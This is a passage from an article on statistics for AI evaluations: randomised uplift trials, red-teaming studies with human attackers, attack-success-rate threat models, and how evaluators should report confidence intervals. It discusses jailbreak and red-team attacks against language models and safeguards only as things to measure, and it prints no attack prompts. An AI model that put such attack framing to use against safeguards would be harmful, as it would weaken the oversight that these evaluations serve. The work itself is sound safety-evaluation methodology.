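Surveys cover much more work but have no random assignment. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and found a median self-reported speedup of 3 times. The median self-reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Such reports can be very inaccurate. The developers in the first trial believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had added 19%.

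METR suspects that the speed and value figures differ because AI changes which tasks people do. Someone might now spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, and so would never have been built. The speedup on that task is very large but worth little. The average speedup therefore depends on whether the task list contains the tasks people would do without AI or the ones they do with it. METR thinks both of its trials probably used a mixture.

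### When one task affects the next

A developer who explores an unfamiliar file with AI's help will be quicker on a later task that involves the same file without AI. This carry-over violates the assumption that a task's result depends only on its own assignment. If 20 tasks affected one another and the lottery split them evenly, each task could have up to 184,756 potential outcomes, one for every possible split, instead of two.

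The coin toss still lets the comparison estimate the average effect of allowing AI on one task while the same developer has it on about half of the others. That may differ from the effect of using AI for everything. In the example of the unfamiliar file, AI also speeds up the tasks done without it, so the comparison understates its benefit. Fisher's randomisation test remains exact, but for the stronger null hypothesis that no split of the tasks would have changed any result.

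Becker and colleagues let developers choose the order of their tasks after the coin toss. A developer who saved the tasks without AI for when they felt most alert would have made AI look worse. No developer reported doing this, but the researchers could not rule it out. The researchers also checked whether developers were learning to use the tools. Leaving out up to each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference to the slowdown.

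Giving each developer the same condition for every task would prevent carry-over between conditions. METR lists this among its options but notes that it would have less power and would make it even harder to recruit people who dislike working without AI. It is clustered assignment, and a textbook formula quoted by Abadie and colleagues gives a rough idea of the cost. When groups are the same size and the effect is constant, clustering multiplies the variance by

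$$1 + \rho_\varepsilon\,\rho_W\,\frac{N}{C}$$

where $\rho_\varepsilon$ is the correlation between the unexplained parts of two results in the same group, $\rho_W$ is the corresponding correlation between their assignments, and *N*/*C* is the average number of tasks per group. With separate coin tosses, $\rho_W$ is about zero and the factor is 1. If each of the 16 developers had kept one condition throughout, $\rho_W$ would have been 1. With 15 tasks each and a $\rho_\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the variance would have been about 2.5 times as large and the standard error about 1.6 times. The actual cost might have been smaller, because differences between developers explained little of the variation in times once the regression included the forecasts.

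### Human attackers

The attacks in the running example are fixed scripts. When people improvise attacks, the result also depends on who is attacking. If one skilled attacker made all ten attempts on variant A and a novice made all ten on B, no analysis could separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the attackers. If each person attacked both variants, every attacker would be a block.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), an early study by the AI company Anthropic, shows how much human attackers can vary. The researchers collected 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers on models that are now far out of date. The crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model, tried to make it behave badly and rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers assigned them to models at random and did not tell them which model they faced.

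About 50 of the crowdworkers produced about 80% of the attacks, and some workers were much more effective than others. Paying workers per batch of conversations also encouraged shortcuts. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term for one group after another, which produced many attacks but little new information.

For a claim about attackers in general, 38,961 is therefore a misleading sample size. If person *k* makes a share $w_k$ of the attacks, differences in skill add as much variance to the average as they would if $1/\sum w_k^2$ people each made the same number of attacks. With 50 people making 80% of the attacks, this effective number of people is at most about 77. Another thousand attacks by the same 50 people would hardly change it.

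Ganguli and colleagues were concerned that different people had attacked different models in different ways, which could distort the comparison between models. They therefore fitted a regression with a random intercept for each red-team member, which gives each person their own baseline level of success and treats those baselines as draws from a common distribution. A model is then not penalised for facing unusually skilled attackers. The regression also adjusted for the harmfulness of the attacker's stated plan and the crowdwork platform they used. The main differences between models remained after these adjustments.

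A random intercept assumes that a skilled attacker has the same advantage against every model. If some people are especially good at defeating one kind of safeguard, the difference between two models varies from person to person, and a claim about new attackers needs a wider interval than this regression gives. The regression would need to let each person's effect differ by model, which requires data from people who have attacked more than one model.

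Attackers can also add variation in how they score conversations. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations on the same scale, their agreement with one another and with the original attacker was low (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the apparent difference between two attackers may therefore come from what each counts as success.

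## Is there a population of tasks to generalise to?

The superpopulation interval for the running example, from 1 to 59 points, assumes that the 20 red-team attacks are a random sample from a wider class of attacks, but nobody sampled them that way. Red teams usually pick attacks because they look dangerous or because they worked on an earlier model. Other evaluators are just as selective, whether they take the newest problems, as Zhou and colleagues did, choose topics by hand or add deliberately hard cases.

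### The case against imaginary populations

Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, criticise the same habit in criminology, where researchers often analyse whatever data they can get. Their example is a survey that asks women in a domestic violence shelter whether they want a restraining order. The researcher could treat the current residents as the whole population. There is then no sampling error, but the results support no conclusion about anyone else. Or the researcher could name a real population, such as everyone who stayed in the area's shelters in the past year, and assume that the residents are a random sample of it. That assumption is probably false, because admissions vary with the season and each shelter's policies.

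Many researchers avoid the problem by imagining a population of all the residents that the same social processes could have produced. Berk and Freedman object that this definition is circular, since the population is simply whatever would make the sample random. They conclude that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary". A superpopulation of "attacks like these 20" has the same defect. Unless the developer says what makes an attack similar, nobody can tell whether a new attack belongs to the population, so nobody can check the interval. According to Sterba (2009), Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell held in their 1979 book on research design that non-random sampling rules out statistical inference from a sample to a population.

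Even if the wider class is real, the usual formula assumes that the evaluator chose each task independently. Berk and Freedman simulated probation officers who cite 50% of offenders just after issuing a citation and 10% otherwise. With 17 citations in 100 cases, the usual standard error is 3.8 percentage points, but the true one is 5.8. When each decision instead depended on one of the previous four cases, the true standard error rose to 6.2 points, although the correlation between consecutive cases was only about 0.12, which a researcher would probably miss.

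Red teams could easily produce this kind of dependence, because someone who has just found a successful attack is likely to try a similar one next. If consecutive attacks had a correlation of 0.4, as in the first simulation, the standard error of variant A's 60% success rate would be about 16 points instead of 11.

### The case for looking beyond the tested tasks

A developer choosing which variant to release needs to know how each will handle attacks that the red team did not try. The fixed-task difference would still be 30 points even if the next hundred attacks all worked better on B. Berk and Freedman accept this limitation and note that treating the data as the population severely restricts what a researcher can generalise.

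In *A First Course in Causal Inference*, Ding calls this "a fair critique" of finite-population inference. Randomisation secures only internal validity, and whether the results extend to other units depends on how the researcher chose the units in the study. Some statisticians treat this as a technical problem and assume a superpopulation. Ding finds this assumption convenient but says it does not really solve the problem.

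Ding and colleagues call the assumption of independent draws "typically untenable", but the superpopulation formula derived from it also gives Neyman's conservative estimate for the tasks at hand. A developer who randomly splits the 20 attacks between the variants can therefore report the 21.8-point standard error without assuming that any wider population exists.

This defence depends on random assignment, which a crossed evaluation doesn't have. When responses are deterministic, the evaluation's 14.7-point standard error can only describe uncertainty about other attacks, so it isn't useful to a reader who rejects the superpopulation.

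### An older dispute about words

Psychologists who study language have had a similar argument about words. Suppose a researcher times 20 people reading ten nouns and ten verbs. Researchers used to average each person's times for the nouns and for the verbs, then test whether the difference was consistent across people. In 1973, Herbert Clark called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". The test accounts for variation between people but not for the chance that other nouns and verbs would give a different result. As Schuurman (2011) summarises the argument, the words in an experiment are a sample of all the words the researcher could have used.

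Clark's solution uses the F statistic, which compares the variation between conditions with the variation expected by chance. $F_1$ averages over words and treats the people as a sample, while $F_2$ averages over people and treats the words as a sample. Clark wanted a statistic, $F'$, that treats both as samples, and proposed a lower bound that is easy to calculate:

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}$$

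If $F_1$ is 8 and $F_2$ is 5 in the experiment on nouns and verbs, both exceed the 5% significance threshold of about 4.4. But min $F'$ is 40/13, or about 3.1, which is below its threshold of about 4.1.

Many researchers instead accepted a result whenever $F_1$ and $F_2$ were both significant. *How to deal with "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen, 1999) showed that this rule produces too many false positives. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson) had found in simulations that $F_1$ or $F_2$ alone could, in extreme cases, give at least ten times as many false positives as intended. But min $F'$ was very conservative when the words differed little from one another.

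Raaijmakers and colleagues also argued that researchers had misunderstood Clark's solution and that the right analysis depends on the design. A researcher can match the words in the two conditions, or counterbalance them so that each word appears in one condition for half the people and in the other for the rest. An unusually difficult word then doesn't favour either condition, and $F_1$ alone can be enough.

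### From words to prompts

Clark's argument applies almost unchanged when an evaluator compares one model's results on two sets of prompts. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model is more vulnerable to one category of misuse than another. The developer takes ten prompts from each category and runs each prompt 100 times. In both categories, the prompts' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so there is no real difference between them.

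If the developer treats the prompts as fixed, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of 1.8 points. But if the developer drew new prompts each time, the difference would have a standard deviation of 13 points. A developer who used the smaller figure to draw conclusions about the categories would report a significant difference in about 78% of such evaluations, instead of the intended 5%. More runs would make this worse, since they shrink the standard error without adding prompts.

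The reply of Raaijmakers and colleagues applies to the crossed design, where both variants face the same attacks, so an attack that is easy against both favours neither. But this cancels only the difficulty that the variants share. The difference between the variants still varies from attack to attack, and that variation produces the 14.7-point standard error. With a crossed design, a claim about new attacks can do without Clark's correction only if the difference is about the same on every attack.

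*A further look at the "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003) discusses the corresponding problem in language research, where only some of the items in a counterbalanced design show the effect. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2011) recommend statistical models that let each condition's effect vary between people and between items wherever the design allows it. For a comparison of two model variants, this means letting the difference between them vary from prompt to prompt.

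Most AI evaluations don't need an equivalent of min $F'$, even for claims about new prompts. In Clark's experiments, one slow reader raises the times for every word. When a model's runs are independent, luck in one run affects only one prompt's score, so Miller's paired standard error is enough. But if the same few people carry out all the attacks, the evaluator has to treat both people and tasks as samples.

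Clark's statistic does not make the words a random sample. A psychologist could get one by drawing nouns at random from a dictionary, but there is no comparable list of all possible attacks.

### What an attack success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators often compare attack success rates without saying what the rates estimate. It proposes that they first define a three-part "probabilistic threat model".

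| Part | What it specifies | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal distribution | Which harmful requests count, and how likely each one is | Undefined beyond "attacks like these 20" |
| Conditions | The attacker's resources, information and constraints | One run of each scripted attack |
| Success criterion | Which responses count as undesirable | The model does something it should refuse |

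For a single attempt, the target is then the probability

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[s(L(P);P)=1\big]$$

where *P* is a request drawn from the goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$, *L*(*P*) is the model's response, and *s* is 1 if the response meets the success criterion. The fixed-task target replaces the goal distribution with a list of 20 attacks, each with equal weight. It still needs the conditions and the success criterion.

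Chouldechova and colleagues use a published comparison of two attack methods on the same model to show how much the conditions matter. The first method had a reported success rate of 31% and the second 89%, but the first had one scored response per request, while the second could choose the most promising of 392. If each response to a request had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. They liken this to comparing one treatment's three-year survival rate with another's two-year rate. Testing more requests would not make the two percentages comparable, because they estimate different quantities.

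The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose each attack has an 80% or 30% chance of success on A and a 65% or 15% chance on B, which keeps the average rates at 60% and 30%. If the attacker gets ten tries at each task and needs only one success, the average rates rise to 99% and 86%. The difference falls from 30 points to 13, although the attacks and the variants have not changed.

Some test prompts don't belong to the class they are supposed to represent. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 prompts written to violate AI providers' usage policies. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged that one was a request a model could not fulfil without clearly violating OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were harmless. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

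Scoring errors can also distort a comparison. In another of their examples, attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two models, and an automated judge correctly labels 80% of each model's responses. But the judge reports average success rates of 60% and 46%, because it labels more safe responses as harmful for the first model and misses more harmful responses for the second. Neither the fixed-task nor the superpopulation standard error includes this bias.

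A threat model answers part of Berk and Freedman's objection, because it gives the population a definition that other people can examine. It doesn't show that the prompts represent that population. Chouldechova and colleagues treat any mismatch between the prompts and the population as a separate failure of measurement. They make an exception for red teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour, since one example is enough to show that the behaviour is possible.

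### Random assignment does not make the tasks representative

Researchers can use chance to choose which units to study or to divide those units between treatments. William McCall distinguished these uses in a 1923 book quoted by Campbell and Stanley, writing that chance can secure representativeness and that "equivalence may be secured by chance" if there are enough subjects. Randomly assigning attacks to variants provides equivalence between the groups but doesn't make the attacks representative.

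Suppose the wider class consists of 200 attacks with the same proportions as the running example. Of these, 40 succeed on both variants, 80 only on A, 20 only on B and 60 on neither. The developer selects some of these attacks for evaluation and randomly assigns half of those selected to each variant.

| Attacks in the evaluation | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average estimated difference |
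|---|---|---|---|
| All 200, or a random sample | 60% | 30% | +30 points |
| Only those that had worked on A | 100% | 33% | +67 points |
| Only those that had worked on B | 67% | 100% | −33 points |
| Only those that had worked on at least one | 86% | 43% | +43 points |

In every row, random assignment gives an unbiased estimate for the attacks in the evaluation, and Fisher's randomisation test is valid. But the developer's selection of attacks can more than double the difference or reverse its sign. Running both variants on every selected attack would give the same differences. A larger evaluation would only narrow the interval around the wrong value for the class.

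The second row describes a realistic danger. A red team often develops its attacks against the current model, and the developer then uses the successful ones to test new safeguards. Suppose the old and new versions are equally vulnerable, with 40% of attacks succeeding on each, and whether an attack succeeds on one is independent of whether it succeeds on the other. On the saved attacks, the old version's success rate is 100% and the new version's is about 40%, an apparent improvement of about 60 percentage points.

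Berk and Freedman accept calculations that rely only on random assignment. They point out that when researchers randomly divide 1,000 subjects into two groups, the groups are not independent samples from a population, because a subject in one group cannot be in the other. They still say that conventional tests often approximate the correct calculation over possible assignments. They object to applying the result to people who were never candidates for the study.

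### Making the population less imaginary

The best remedy is to sample from a real list, which statisticians call a sampling frame. Berk and Freedman recommend probability sampling whenever possible. A developer could list every conversation from the past month that a filter had flagged as attempted misuse, then draw 20 at random. Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing success rates between risk categories is clearly meaningful when the prompts come from actual user interactions. They contrast such prompts with test sets that people may have written using "rather arbitrary heuristics".

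The interval would then describe last month's flagged conversations, but not attempts that the filter missed or techniques that attackers invent next month. Twenty random conversations might also include none of the rare, severe attempts that worry the developer most. The developer could sample those attempts at a higher rate and give each one less weight in the average, much as Nitarach and colleagues did with suspicious bank transactions.

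If the developer already has a hand-picked set, weighting can bring its mix of tasks closer to a stated use. Suppose the 20 attacks belong to two families of ten. In the first family, attacks succeed on A 70 percentage points more often than on B, while in the second they succeed on A 10 points less often. The plain average is 30 points. If the second family makes up 90% of real attempts, the weighted difference is

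$$0.1 \times 70 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -2 \text{ points}$$

so variant B no longer looks safer. For the 20 attacks themselves, this weighted difference is exact. For the wider class, its standard error is about 16 points if the attacks in each family are a random sample of that family.

Weighting doesn't make that last condition true. If the red team kept only the first-family attacks that worked on A, reweighting the family would not restore the ones it discarded. Berk and Freedman note that proper weights require each unit's probability of selection, which researchers rarely know for a convenience sample. Weights based on frequency may also be the wrong choice for red teaming, because a determined attacker will use whichever family works best, and one severe success may matter more than a hundred trivial ones.

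A developer with neither a sampling frame nor usage data can still use the superpopulation interval to report that, if the tested attacks are exchangeable with the others in a named class, the average difference in that class is probably between 1 and 59 points. Exchangeable means that swapping a tested attack for an untested one would not change the joint probabilities of the results. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws from a single unknown distribution, as the usual formula assumes.

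Exchangeability is a factual assumption that readers can challenge, though it doesn't require a random draw. Choosing attacks because they worked on A violates it. So does training variant B to resist the 20 attacks before the test, because B might then block those attacks and remain vulnerable to others. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a similar problem with benchmarks, when developers include the test questions in a new model's training data. Testing on the newest problems reduces that risk, but those problems may resemble next month's more closely than they resemble last year's.

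The developer can test the assumption by repeating the study. Berk and Freedman prefer this to calculating what a repeat would show. A second red team could write 20 new attacks without seeing the first set or its results. Under exchangeability, the difference between A and B on the new attacks should fall between −11 and 71 points about 95% of the time. This range is wider than the original interval because both sets of attacks vary. A result outside the range would be strong evidence that the first set was unusual. A result inside it would only weakly support the assumption, since the range includes zero, meaning no difference between the variants.

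## Which uncertainty should an evaluation report state?

Readers can't use an interval without knowing whether it covers the choice of tasks, the variation between runs or both. AI developers publish safety tests of new models in model reports, also called system cards, and some of these give no interval. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a reporting standard called STREAM. These were among the more detailed reports available. All three included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures, but only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for it.

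The missing information matters most for small tests. Anthropic's report included a private test of bioweapons knowledge with 33 questions. If a model gets about half of them right, the textbook 95% interval is about 35 percentage points wide for a claim about similar questions, but its width could be close to zero for a claim about only those 33. Reed and colleagues also point out that the report gave no example question, so a reader could not tell which questions would count as similar.

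Other published evaluations differ in what their intervals cover.

| Evaluation or software | What the interval covers |
|---|---|
| Soil carbon assessment, 600 items (2026) | Repeated calls to the model only |
| Zhou and colleagues, 99 coding problems (2026) | Two intervals, one for runs only and one for problems and runs |
| Nitarach and colleagues, bank transactions (2026) | The draw of transactions, with variation between runs reported separately |
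| Terminal-Bench, fewer than 100 agent tasks | Runs only, according to Wang |
| Default standard error in the Inspect software | Tasks and runs together |

An evaluator who accepts Inspect's default has to add this information, because the software prints only a number.

### What the guidance requires

The US government's guidance on automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, is voluntary. NIST released the initial draft in January 2026, with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and took comments until 31 March. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which still linked to the initial draft.

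According to Princeton University researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft identifies two sources of variation that add together, randomness in the model's responses and the hypothetical sampling of test items. These are the two parts of Miller's variance formula, so in a crossed evaluation, stating which of them an interval includes also identifies the interval's target.

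The draft also recommends that evaluators consider publishing results for each item. The Princeton researchers want them to report how much each task's result varied between runs as well. Two agents can have the same average score even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different ones each time. The fixed-task standard error would be zero for the first agent but not for the second.

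Both intervals leave out some uncertainty. The draft warns that the statistical analysis may not account for factors such as the prompt format. Format made a difference on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's report used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When the test's designers required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. More questions or runs in the easier format would not have shown how the models compared in the harder one.

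The International Network's document recommends "appropriate uncertainty quantification, such as standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals", but does not ask evaluators to state what the interval covers. Red-team tests, studies of how much AI helps people, and the interpretation of results are outside its scope. It recommends several runs per item and suggests reserving 20–30% of a benchmark's items for the final result, with most of the others used to tune prompts and settings. A benchmark of 100 items would then leave only 20 to 30 for the final evaluation. If the evaluator chooses those items at random, they represent a real list, the full benchmark. But the result describes the tuned model's performance on items that were not used for tuning, and the model may do better on the items that were.

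Canada's industry department, ISED, published similar advice from several government institutes in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which tells evaluators to report uncertainty, limitations and potential sources of error.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting benchmark tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, is more specific. It was published after the three model reports that Reed and colleagues checked. At minimum, a report must give a measure of uncertainty and state the confidence level of any confidence interval. For full credit, it must also state the number of runs. A separate criterion covers the number of test items and, if the evaluator used only some of them, how they were chosen. But a report can meet all these criteria without stating whether the interval accounts for the choice of items.

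The standard's own sample text has this gap. It reports a score of 47.3% from ten full runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. Another sample gives a standard deviation of 8.2 points for the same score. If that is the spread between runs, the interval should extend

$$1.96 \times \frac{8.2}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 5.1 \text{ points}$$

to either side, which is very close to the 5.2 points printed. The interval therefore appears to cover only run-to-run variation, but a reader shouldn't have to work this out.

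The omission could affect a safety decision. Suppose a developer decides in advance that a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability, and a model then answers the same 24 of 48 questions correctly on every run. Its score on this test is exactly 50%, which is below the threshold. But the textbook 95% interval for its score on similar questions runs from 36% to 64%. To rule out the ability in general, the developer could require the upper end of this superpopulation interval to be below 60%, and this model would not meet that requirement.

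A checklist for authors at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, gives the most direct instruction. The checklist, reprinted in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), says that the "factors of variability that the error bars are capturing should be clearly stated". Authors should also explain how they calculated the error bars, what they assumed, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. An AI developer could apply the same rule to a model report with almost no extra work.

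Guidance for studies that randomise people or tasks is less settled. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a framework that adds transparency, repeatability and verification to four established kinds of validity. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a NIST draft on measuring uplift, which is how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task. NIST opened it for comment on 24 November 2026, with a deadline of 22 February.

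### Matching the interval to the claim

The right interval depends on both the claim and the design.

| Claim | Crossed | Split |
|---|---|---|
| This variant did better on these tasks | The observed difference, with no interval if responses never vary. Otherwise, a fixed-task interval from repeated runs. Leaves out other tasks. | Neyman's interval, which is usually too wide for this claim, or an exact interval if scores are fixed. Leaves out other tasks. |
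| It would do better on tasks like these | A paired interval, clustered if the evaluator sampled groups of tasks. Leaves out bias in how the tasks were chosen. | Neyman's interval, which is no longer conservative. Leaves out bias in how the tasks were chosen. |
| The change caused the difference | The observed difference or, if responses vary, a sign-flip test or fixed-task interval. Leaves out anything else that differed between the variants' runs. | Fisher's randomisation test for an effect on any task, or Neyman's interval for the average effect. Leaves out other changes made with the variant and tasks dropped after assignment. |

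An interval alone is not enough to support the causal claim in either design. For example, if the developer tested B a week later with a different scoring model, the change in scoring model could explain part of the gap. Testing the variants during the same period, in random order, makes such explanations less likely.

Even if the test conditions were identical, the result reflects all the differences between A and B together. If B has both new safeguards and a new system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), the comparison can't show which blocked the attacks. To find out, the developer would need to test a third variant with only one of the changes.

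A claim about a training method is broader still, because training usually involves random choices and the same method could produce a somewhat different model next time. If B is the only model trained with the new safeguards, the evaluation has a sample of one for the claim that this kind of training makes models safer. The developer would have to train several models, because adding attacks would not enlarge that sample. The NeurIPS checklist includes random initialisation among the factors that error bars might cover.

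### Three ways to report the example

For a crossed evaluation, a claim about only the 20 attacks could read:

> Of these 20 attacks, 12 succeeded against variant A and 6 against variant B, a difference of 30 percentage points. Each variant gave the same result every time we repeated an attack, so we report no standard error for the difference on these 20 attacks.

The developer has to repeat the attacks to justify the second sentence. If each attack ran only once, the report should instead state that run-to-run variation is unknown.

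The same results could support a claim about similar attacks:

> If these 20 attacks are exchangeable with others in [named class], we estimate that attacks in that class succeed 30 percentage points more often against A than against B (95% Bonett–Price interval: −1 to 56 points). Our red team chose the 20 attacks by hand.

Naming the method matters here because the usual paired interval excludes zero and the other interval includes it. A developer who chose between them after seeing the results could decide whether to announce a significant difference, so the developer should commit to a method before the test.

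For a split evaluation, the report could read:

> We randomly assigned ten of the 20 attacks to each variant. Six succeeded against A and three against B, a difference of 30 percentage points (Neyman standard error 22.4 points, 95% interval −14 to 74 points). This standard error is conservative (it tends to be too large) for the average difference on these 20 attacks.

The developer could use the same standard error for a claim about similar attacks, but would have to remove the last sentence, name the wider class and explain how the red team chose the attacks.

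None of these statements uses the phrase "no significant difference", which readers often take to mean that two variants performed alike. That would be false for the 20 attacks in the crossed evaluation.

### What a reader needs to recalculate the interval

A reader who disagrees with the evaluator's choice of target should be able to calculate the other interval. The minimum information is as follows.

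| What to report | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| How the tasks were chosen | To judge whether they represent a wider class, and to apply the finite population correction if they came from a list of known size |
| The assignment rule | Fixed group sizes, separate coin tosses and matched pairs lead to different standard errors and randomisation tests |
| Tasks per variant | To calculate the standard error in a split design |
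| Runs per task | To separate run-to-run variation from differences between tasks |
| Groups of related tasks, and who carried them out | To decide whether to cluster |
| Exclusions, with reasons and timing | To check whether they changed the target or biased the comparison |
| The score for each task and run, under each variant tested | To calculate either interval |

Task-level scores matter most in a crossed evaluation. If the developer reports only that attacks succeeded on A in 12 of 20 tasks and on B in 6, the paired standard error for similar attacks could be anywhere from 10.5 to 20.6 points, depending on how often the same attacks succeeded on both. In this simple case, it is enough to report how many attacks succeeded on both variants, only on A, only on B, and on neither. With repeated runs, the reader needs the number of successes for each task under each variant.

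Excluding even one task can change the conclusion. Suppose two attacks succeeded only on B, and the developer drops one of them because the people scoring it disagreed. The estimated difference rises from 30 points to 37, and the Bonett–Price interval, which was −1 to 56 points, becomes 6 to 61 and so excludes zero. A sample passage in *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes a similar rule, in which graders exclude a question if they can't agree. Such a rule may be reasonable, but the evaluator should set it in advance and report how many exclusions came from each variant.

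Developers have good reasons not to publish attacks that work. They can still publish a table that lists each attack's group and scores under an anonymous number, which is enough to recalculate the intervals without revealing the prompts. If the group names are also sensitive, letters can replace them. Readers would still have to trust the developer's description of how the attacks were chosen, or rely on an outside reviewer who has seen the attacks.

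### Would two intervals confuse readers?

A reader who sees two intervals for the same difference, such as "30 points, exactly" and "30 points, from −1 to 56", may think one is a mistake, or may quote whichever supports a conclusion they already hold. A single interval is also easier to put in a chart.

But an unlabelled interval can mislead in either direction. Readers who take a fixed-task interval as a claim about similar tasks will be overconfident, as the simulation by Zhou and colleagues showed. Readers may also dismiss a difference that certainly exists if they take a superpopulation interval as a claim about the tested tasks. For example, the interval from −1 to 56 points includes zero, even though eight of the 20 attacks work on A and not on B. If those eight scripts are circulating among attackers, a developer would be wrong to treat the variants as equally safe.

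Keller and colleagues say the choice of target depends on the evaluator's goals, but advise always defining it explicitly. A report doesn't always need two intervals. A split evaluation normally has one standard error for both targets, and a crossed evaluation with deterministic responses needs no fixed-task interval. Two intervals are useful mainly when both variants attempt every task, responses vary and the report makes claims about both targets.

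Otherwise, the report can give one interval for its main claim, state in the same sentence which tasks it applies to, and publish the task-level scores for anyone who wants to calculate the other interval. For example, a developer checking whether a patch blocks 20 known attacks should report the fixed-task result, while one deciding which variant to release should report the interval for similar attacks and explain how the red team chose the 20.
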